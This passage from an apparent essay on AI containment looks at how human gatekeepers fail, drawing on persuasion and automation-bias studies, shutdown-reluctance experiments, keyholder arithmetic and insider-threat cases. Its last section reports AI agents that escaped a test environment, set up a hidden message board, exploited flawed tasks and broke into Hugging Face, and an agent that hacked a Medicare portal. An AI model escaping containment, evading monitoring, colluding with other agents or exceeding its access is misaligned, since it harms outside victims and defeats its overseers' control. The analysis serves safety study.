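A laboratory would consult a very capable system mainly about questions its staff can't answer, where feedback is slow or missing. Mixing in questions with known answers would expose a system that was always wrong, but not one that gave good answers until the question that mattered, like the generous AI in Carl Feynman's story. Jones and colleagues tested a small version of this. In their first experiment, with 123 students, some participants had four conversations with an accurate AI before it argued for a false answer in the fifth. It persuaded them far more often than chance would predict. Only 24 people were in that position, though, and they had felt unsure about the last question from the start.

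In another experiment, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record helped the AI more than the humans. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. People who said on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard resisted best.

### Reluctance to switch a machine off

Detecting manipulation helps only if somebody then stops the system. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would switch off a robot that asked them not to. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a weekly schedule and playing a question game with a robot that a hidden experimenter controlled. They could then switch it off if they liked. More participants left it on when it objected than when it stayed silent.

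Participants hesitated longest before switching off a robot that had been businesslike and then objected, although the researchers had expected a friendly robot's plea to cause the most hesitation. This may be because the emotion didn't fit the robot's earlier behavior. If so, a dull, factual system is not necessarily easier to switch off than a charming one.

These participants were free to choose. In earlier experiments that Horstmann and colleagues review, researchers gave orders instead, and everyone obeyed. In one experiment, participants gave a robot what they believed was the strongest electric shock, though many felt sorry for it. In another, participants smashed a small robot with a hammer. An overseer may therefore find it easier to carry out a shutdown that somebody else has ordered than to decide on one alone.

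More recent work suggests that a machine need not talk or look human to have some of this effect. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes beside an industrial robotic arm that seemed to watch them, then press its off switch. When all the motors cut out at once, most described the arm as having died, and when it folded itself up first, most said it had gone to sleep. The experiment did not test whether people would refuse to shut the arm down. Oberlender and Erel also cite 2024 research by Őrsi and colleagues, in which people who liked robots were more willing to grant a robot's request to stay on.

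People can hesitate to harm a machine for reasons other than sympathy. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers told people to hit a robot, and participants gave many reasons for pausing, including the robot's cost, suspicion of a trick and working out how to hit it. An engineer might likewise hesitate to halt a large AI system because the shutdown would waste a month of work.

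### Accepting output without checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to accept a machine's error without any persuasion, if they aren't checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that some researchers use a strict measure, counting only cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. It also cites an older meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

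The best evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's, after statistical adjustment.

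*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
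|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those further along in their training had less than a tenth of the odds of showing the bias compared with the less advanced trainees, though the sample was very small.

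Other researchers have found much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. When experts did work that resembled their own jobs, the bias was usually weak or absent. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is reassuring about whether physicians routinely copy a chatbot, but it can't show what they would have done if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

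The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Real stakes may make people check more carefully, and checking may be easier in some jobs. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. Similarly, an engineer could be less likely to investigate an alert about a boxed system if investigating it takes an hour and dismissing it takes one click.

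### Warnings, labels and training

A brief warning can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a language model that was trying to change their political views. Some first received a warning that language models can sound confident while giving selective information, and that someone may have instructed the model to persuade. Without the warning, participants' opinions changed by an average of 8.4 points. The warning reduced that change by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%.

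In the second experiment, some people also learned which way the model would argue, but this gave them no significant extra protection. The warning didn't noticeably reduce participants' general trust in AI, so a laboratory could probably warn its staff without putting them off a useful system. However, these participants saw the warning once, shortly before a brief conversation, whereas a gatekeeper would see it every day and might soon stop reading it.

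Knowing that a machine wrote a message seems to help less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages moved people's views of various policies by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of participants who saw a label saying that an AI or a human wrote the message believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes an experiment in which people found the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. People may need to be told that the speaker has an aim, not only that it is an AI.

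There is less evidence about training. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it and still made more mistakes when the AI made mistakes, so the course didn't remove automation bias. The trial couldn't test whether the course reduced it, because every physician had the same training.

### How much of this applies to a gatekeeper

Moving an average opinion by ten points is very different from getting a trained and forewarned person to break a rule. Most participants had no reason to resist, no colleagues to consult and no job to lose. A small average shift can still matter if it is enough to make a few people act.

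A persuasive effect that is modest on average can still worry someone guarding against a rare event. Suppose a laboratory could score each employee's willingness to release its AI from 0 to 100, and that anyone above 50 would release it. If the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 15, about 0.4% of employees are above 50. Raising everyone's score by ten points would increase that to about 2.3%, nearly six times as many. If a warning halved the shift, about 1% would be above 50. The scores and the threshold are invented, and the petition experiments are a reason to doubt that a change of opinion leads so directly to action.

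Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed many of their participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A long wait between a gatekeeper's decision and the release would therefore let much of the influence wear off, provided that the AI couldn't talk to the gatekeeper in the meantime. Without a wait, the gatekeeper could release the AI before the influence faded.

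Nobody has tested whether a persuasive AI's effect on someone grows over months of conversation. The nearest experiments lasted three or four weeks and dealt with personal matters. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those whose conversations were personal, the preference for discussing such matters with an AI rose by 11.6%, and the preference for a human fell by 10.3%. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found, also over four weeks, that emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants who had used a flattering AI for three weeks were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. These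 results make it plausible that trust would keep growing, but seeking personal advice from an AI is very different from giving it network access.

A superintelligence might also be much more persuasive than any model in these trials. In the 2025 political trial, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that trend continued, ten thousand times as much computing would add only about six points. But the trend comes from short political chats with models from 2025 or earlier, and a far more capable system might use methods that those models did not.

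Training made a bigger difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used a second program to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies from a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, enough to match a much larger commercial model. A system's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on what its developers choose to train it for.

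In all these persuasion trials, a person also told the model what to argue for. The trials show what a confined AI could do for a director who asked, such as drafting messages to a doubtful board member for the director to send under his or her own name. They don't show whether the AI would try to persuade anyone without being asked.

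## Adding more guards, in arithmetic and in practice

A laboratory that doubts its gatekeeper can appoint more of them. If any one of them can open the box alone, each appointment adds a way out, but if they must all agree, each adds another person who has to approve the AI's release. Vermeer and Heitzenrater meant the second arrangement when they suggested multi-party approval as a defence against a persuasive AI. How much protection it gives depends on whether the gatekeepers fail independently or together.

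### Ten people with keys

Suppose a laboratory has ten keyholders, and each has a 2% chance per year of giving way to an argument, a bribe or exhaustion. Assume for now that one person's failure doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

If any one of the ten can release the system, it stays inside only if all ten refuse. The chance of that is 0.98 to the power of 10, or about 82%, so the yearly risk of a wrongful release is about 18%. If the laboratory instead names two people and requires both to consent, the risk falls to 0.02 × 0.02, which is 0.04%, or one year in 2,500.

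A laboratory might prefer to let any two of the ten approve a release, so that work doesn't stop when somebody is on holiday. Nobody gives way in 81.7% of years and exactly one person does in 16.7%, which leaves about a 1.6% chance that at least two people give way. This is forty times the risk with two named people, because ten people form 45 possible pairs and a persuader needs only one of them. Staff would probably describe both arrangements as "the two-person rule".

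The calculation so far assumes that people fail separately. If there is also a 1% chance each year that something makes every keyholder fail at once, such as an order from their superiors, the annual risk with two named people becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0004, or about 1.04%. Over ten years the risk is about 10%, compared with 0.4% without the shared cause.

| Who must consent to a release | Yearly risk if people fail separately | Yearly risk with a 1% shared cause added |
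|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 18.3% | 19.1% |
| Any two of ten | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Two named people | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Three named people | 0.0008% | 1.00% |

A third signature hardly changes the last column. Halving the chance of the shared cause would cut the two-person risk to about 0.54%, which is lower than any number of extra signatures could bring it.

Even without an order from above, one keyholder giving way can make the other more likely to do so. If one would give way half the time once the other had, the chance that both do is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, which is 25 times the original figure. Such a rate seems quite possible in a small team where people countersign a trusted colleague's request out of courtesy.

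Anyone who can change the rule also holds a key. If the director alone can suspend the two-person rule, and has the same 2% chance of giving way as everyone else, the risk rises from 0.04% to about 2.04%.

The 2% and the 1% are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for an AI laboratory. The conclusion about independence doesn't depend much on them, because a shared cause accounts for most of the risk whenever it is more likely than two separate failures in the same year.

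### The most optimistic keyholder decides

The danger that a keyholder will give way remains even when all ten are honest and think carefully. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some action alone and all want what is best for everybody. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too high as too low.

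Suppose releasing the AI would do harm, so the true value of releasing it is negative. A member who overestimates that value by enough will release the AI anyway. If each member has probability *p* of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of *N* members makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula that gave 18% for the ten keyholders. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is −1 and the errors in members' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a mistaken release is then about 16% with one member, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten.

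When anyone in this group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for all of them, even though the average member judges correctly. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that everyone else in the world interested in the item may have thought the price too high.

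One historical example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A keyholder who knows about the curse can allow for it. Someone who favours release when nine equally informed colleagues do not should treat their reluctance as evidence against it. In a version of the model where the true value is as likely to be good as bad, a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero. With two possible actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, so Bostrom and colleagues also suggest simpler remedies, such as a majority vote. In the example where release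 has a value of −1, five people who can each act alone will release the AI by mistake about 58% of the time, compared with about 3% if they all abide by a majority vote.

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If release had a true value of +1, ten people would approve it unanimously only about 18% of the time. A laboratory might accept that, since it can usually reconsider a refusal but may not be able to undo a release. The same reasoning favours requiring several people to approve wider access for the system but letting any one person halt it. A needless halt wastes time, but the staff can restart the system.

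Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the means to act because they judged the action harmful. A vote among an AI laboratory's keyholders would leave out researchers who thought the system too dangerous to build, and nearly everyone a release would affect.

There is also a historical objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have made the past better, though they suspect people remember mavericks' successes more readily than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work, gives this concession much more weight. For an AI box, the objection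 supports letting any one person warn outsiders or stop the machine much more than it supports letting any one person open the box.

### How extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare parts so that one can take over when another fails. Sagan described how this approach can backfire, especially when the spares are people.

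An added part may cause all the others to fail. Sagan's example, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the number of engines on an airliner. A spare engine helps if another one stops, but any engine may also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the aircraft in this way. If, for illustration, each engine fails once in a thousand flights, a plane with one engine crashes once per thousand flights, a plane with two about 0.8 times, and a plane with three about 1.2 times. Boeing chose two engines for its 777 after a similar calculation. An armed guard secretly working for the attackers is like the engine that catches fire, and so is a keyholder who can open an AI box alone.

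People, unlike engines, also know that they have a backup. Each may do less, assuming someone else will do the work, which Sagan called social shirking. A backup can also encourage managers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Sagan read the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. Engineers had warned that cold weather could stop a rubber seal in the booster from closing in time. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold disabled both. Other writers blame pressure to launch, or an engineering culture that had come to accept such risks, so the case doesn't prove Sagan's reading. Even so, a safety reviewer could easily approve wider access for an AI system because a monitor will be watching, while the monitor's designers rely on the reviewer.

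Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied that these dangers are real but that their size is a guess. Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's model of shirking starts with a single guard who is 75% effective and subtracts 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness for each guard added. Protection then peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, protection climbs to about 92% and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it approaches 100% and stays there as many more guards are added. No public data showed which curve was right.

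Bunn added that a very small guard force has too few people to enforce a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. A traitor also does less damage among twenty defenders than among five. But Bunn noted that a site hiring in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully and make tired guards work longer hours.

A computer simulation partly supports Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) modelled managers who respond to every fall in security by hiring more guards. Security improved at first, then declined as more infiltrators got in among the recruits. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself but left the system close to one. The result depended on the assumption that the number of guards grows while the organisation's capacity to supervise them stays the same. This would be true of a laboratory that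 doubled its keyholders but kept one security officer.

### What insiders have done elsewhere

Ten years after their exchange, Bunn and Sagan wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) together, drawing on failures at nuclear sites, banks, military bases and other places. They looked for failures, so their cases can't show how often guarded institutions fail, but they do show whether people in such places fail independently, as the 0.04% figure assumes.

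In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault only two managers together could open. The robbers seized the families of two managers and forced the pair to help. Prosecutors later accused one of them of being a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. Two authorised people took part, as the rule required, but the threats to their families gave both the same reason to comply, and no background check could have revealed those threats in advance.

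Other groups of insiders conspire willingly. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. This figure is not the chance that two given colleagues will conspire, but it is too large for designers to ignore, and they often ignore it anyway. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most respondents rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to several insiders working together. Yet in 1998 a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

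Guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, according to the same database. This fits Sagan's warning but doesn't settle the argument with Bunn, because nobody knows how many thefts the guards prevented.

There is good evidence that people who share a job sometimes leave it to each other. In 2009 an army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in Texas. Before the shooting, FBI-led teams in two cities had each assumed that the other was following his emails with a suspected terrorist, and neither was. His superiors had also given him good written reviews despite his poor work and openly violent views, partly because he was about to transfer to another base and would no longer be their responsibility.

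In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores enough uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and took it for construction work. More guards of the same kind would probably have ignored the same alarms. Staff at an AI laboratory could also start ignoring alarms fairly quickly if their monitoring systems produced false ones all day.

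In 2004, Bunn hoped that mock attacks would provide data on how well guards perform. That January, the US Energy Department's inspector general found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had been cheating in such exercises for years. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target, and some guards reportedly disabled the sensors that recorded when they had been shot. The force earned "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. If a laboratory paid its gatekeepers based on their results in persuasion tests, they would have a similar reason to learn the script beforehand.

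People who understand a safeguard best are also well placed to get round it. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, worked in counterintelligence and searched the bureau's own database for his name to see whether anyone suspected him. Senior people can also overrule a safeguard. In 1984, after a military assault on Sikh separatists, officials suggested moving the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. Gandhi refused, asking how she could claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two of the bodyguards then killed her. Her reason was decent, and excluding people by religion would have wronged loyal guards. But the protection depended on one person's willingness to leave it in place, and she had many other things to consider.

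Warning signs are less useful than they seem. In a study of insiders who committed computer sabotage, colleagues or supervisors had noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of them. But the study included only saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many other employees worried their colleagues and never sabotaged anything.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, sent them and acted alone. Ivins died in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial.

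Investigators traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept. They also found that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night and at weekends just before the mailings. This was unusual for him, and he could give no good reason for it. The anthrax vaccine programme he had spent his career on was in trouble, and it revived after the attacks. Bunn and Sagan accept the department's conclusion and think Ivins probably meant to draw attention to the danger of anthrax rather than to kill. If so, loyalty tests would have screened for the wrong thing, because his motive was partly a warped version of the laboratory's own mission.

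The scientific part of the case is weaker than the department made it sound. The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found in 2011 that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it, since some of the matching mutations might have arisen separately. The council also found no scientific basis for judging how long the preparation took. Estimates ran from a few days to several months, which makes it harder to know what the late nights mean. The council took no view on Ivins's guilt and did not review the rest of the investigation. At the release of the findings, a university president told reporters that the evidence was consistent with the FBI's conclusion but "not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011).

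If the department is right, a trusted scientist could work alone at night with a deadly stock, so the any-one-of-ten rule applied in the laboratory. Requiring a second person in the room would have made the crime harder. If the department is wrong, the culprit escaped an investigation that took 600,000 hours of work. For a time that investigation focused publicly on another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the genetic analysis later cleared. Neither possibility suggests that an institution can safely rely on catching the right person afterwards.

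Belgium's investigators had a similar problem after sabotage at the Doel nuclear power plant, near Antwerp. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel's fourth reactor. The turbine overheated, and the reactor shut down automatically and stayed out of service until December. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the Belgian nuclear regulator reported no danger to the public. The operator concluded that somebody had drained the oil on purpose. The plant controlled who could enter, but knowing who was in the building did not show who had done it, and the authorities never publicly identified a culprit. An AI laboratory should be able to do better, because computers can record which account gave each command, provided that the insider can't edit the record or use a colleague's account.

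### Prisoners who ask to leave

Sceptics of the AI-box experiment often bring up prisons, which are the best counterexample to pessimism about gatekeepers. Prisoners presumably argue for release all the time and rarely get it that way, though guards are no harder to fool than other people. One participant in the forum thread that Byzantine Laser started argued that this is because a prisoner has to convince a system, which can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions.

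Byzantine Laser extended the argument. A guard won over by a prisoner must still get the prisoner past a colleague at the front gate, who barely knows the prisoner and has no reason to help. The first guard can foresee this and is therefore less likely to try. In the earlier arithmetic, the guard at the gate fails independently of the first. Byzantine Laser suggested the same arrangement for AI, much as Jimmy Wales had kept the key away from whoever talks to the machine.

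This is a good design, and prisons show that people can run something like it for decades. But prisoners do talk their way out officially, by convincing a parole board, and the board can be wrong even when everyone follows the rules. An AI could similarly pass a safety review by behaving well. Prisoners can also make a lot of progress toward escape without convincing anyone who has the power to release them.

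In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, had grown close to both men and smuggled in tools for them. She hid some in frozen meat, which a guard, Gene Palmer, carried to Matt without putting it through a metal detector. Palmer had accepted paintings from Matt and done him favours, and said he knew nothing about the tools. The men escaped without needing either employee to open the front gate, which neither could have done.

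The state inspector general's 2016 report on the escape described failures well beyond those two people. Officers at the entrance did not properly search the bags that staff brought in. Guards were supposed to check during the night that each bed held a living person, but Sweat left his cell night after night for months to work on the escape route. Cell searches were careless too. The prison had several layers of security that were separate on paper, but the same complacency among staff weakened them all.

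Palmer's part is the closest match in these records to the fears about AI boxes. Matt was pleasant and useful over a long period, and Palmer came to see small exceptions as harmless, without Matt having to win an argument about freedom. Carl Feynman's imaginary superintelligence got its visitors to want more from it in the same way, though Matt used paintings.

### Where the comparison breaks down

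AI laboratories share the conditions behind many of these failures. Their staff do repetitive work, deal with false alarms and have deadlines, and their managers can make exceptions. A single lapse rarely leads to disaster, so each one makes the rule seem stricter than necessary. These conditions would weaken a box even if the AI inside never tried to leave.

A confined AI is very different from uranium or a prisoner. Uranium can't talk, and a stock-taker can eventually discover that some of it is gone. A researcher who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A prisoner can befriend only so many guards, but a confined AI might talk to all ten keyholders on the same afternoon, using on each what it had learned from the others. The AI would then be the shared cause of any failures among them. This makes the 0.04% figure least trustworthy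 in the situation that worries people most, unless at least one keyholder never talks to the system or reads anything it has written.

A laboratory also has some advantages over a prison. It can record every conversation, pause the AI overnight and run drills in which staff receive the same request. But prison managers have had thousands of escapes to learn from, while a laboratory holding a superintelligence might not survive the first escape.

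The banks, power stations and prisons in these records were all trying to stop their own staff from acting against the institution. None of their rules protects outsiders from the institution. If a director appoints both keyholders, sets their pay and can dismiss them, the arrangement gives them a shared cause of failure.

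## How overseers at AI companies have behaved

AI companies have held capable unreleased systems for several years, and what is public about their staff's conduct includes cases of all three failures. Carelessness is the best documented, partly because careless people have less reason than dishonest ones to hide what happened.

### An engineer who took the machine's side

In 2021 and 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, tested LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, for hateful or discriminatory language. After months of conversation he came to believe that it was a person. He took his case to his managers, who investigated and rejected it. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff about what he considered Google's unethical conduct. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. He sent a last message to a mailing list of about 200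 colleagues, asking them to take care of LaMDA in his absence. The Washington Post reported the story in June 2022, and Google dismissed him in July.

In 1998, Billy Brown listed lawsuits and appeals to reporters among the ways an AI might get out of a box, and Lemoine later tried versions of both. He told Wired that LaMDA had asked for the lawyer. But the conversation he published is poor evidence that LaMDA persuaded him. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it agreed. Language models of that period tended to go along with whatever a user suggested, so Lemoine probably did much of the persuading himself.

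Google's controls held, in that Lemoine had no power to release LaMDA, his managers weren't persuaded, and only a transcript got out. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to the system and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. One person in several hundred is a low rate, but it would be far too high if each of them could release the system alone. If 300 people each have an independent 1-in-300 chance of being won over, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will be. LaMDA was also weak by today's standards, so a current system might win over more people.

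### Customers who wanted their model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying subscribers, and the company did. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

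OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o without anyone there feeling attached to it, because the pressure came from customers, much as it came from the grateful visitors in Carl Feynman's story. The comparison is limited because the model was already a public product, restoring it cost little, and GPT-5 had a troubled launch. A company might well refuse the same request for a system it thought dangerous.

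An earlier episode with the same model is closer to a gatekeeper's problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because the automatic tests looked good and users who had tried it liked it. It called this the wrong decision. The people deciding on the release had given more weight to the approval of users the model was flattering than to the testers' unease.

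### What OpenAI's staff took for granted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report give the company's account of what its staff had believed and done.

OpenAI staff tested models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, and relied on isolation to make up for their absence. They left the filters off to measure the most the models could do. That is a reasonable way to measure ability, but it makes safety depend heavily on the isolation and on whoever is monitoring it.

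The agents' containment was weaker than staff thought. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that offered an indirect one. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out the investigation.

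The staff had also given the agents tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Some agents had much larger reasoning budgets than any customer gets, so they could keep trying for days. After the break-in, staff went back through old records and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in unintended ways.

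OpenAI had a program for monitoring its models' written reasoning. But according to its technical report, the company had aimed the program mainly at the coding assistants its employees used, and less at research runs like this one.

People did receive warnings. The table sets out what staff could see and how they responded, according to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What staff could see | What they did |
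|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incidents |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff on call to the message board and the test behind it | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
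| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to the agents' activity | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not notice the agents' message board for weeks. OpenAI's later account is more troubling in one respect, because a team did notice the board about two weeks after the first message appeared, and so did the staff on call in June. The company had the information it needed, but it was spread among people who either didn't see what it meant or didn't pass it on.

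The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend in hindsight, since the agents got into Hugging Face's systems two weeks later. It may have looked sensible that day because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Someone who expects such activity can explain away a real alarm, as the guards at Y-12 did when they mistook the protesters' hammering for construction work. OpenAI has since promised to settle who may pause or end a run, which suggests that this was unclear at the time.

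The 5 July repairs show a narrower mistake. Responders treated the incident as a fault in one service and fixed it competently. They removed exposed credentials, blocked the known route and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. But the same models went back to the same impossible tasks and found another way out within about a day. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that security fixes alone are a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

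OpenAI writes that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, though the company improved the monitor using what it had learned about these same agents. It is also unclear whether people would have acted on the alert, since the June alert arrived much earlier than that and the people who received it let the test run.

Hugging Face discovered the AI break-in before OpenAI did. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI alerted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also dates OpenAI's discovery to about a week after the event.

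The case doesn't fit neatly into the ceiling argument, which separates wrongful release by people from failure of the walls. No one at OpenAI authorised the agents to leave, so under the formula this was a failure of the walls. But the people overseeing the test could have stopped it, and they restarted it after the first repair. A laboratory that estimated the reliability of its staff by counting authorised releases would miss nearly everything that went wrong here.

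### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

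Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. The company then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

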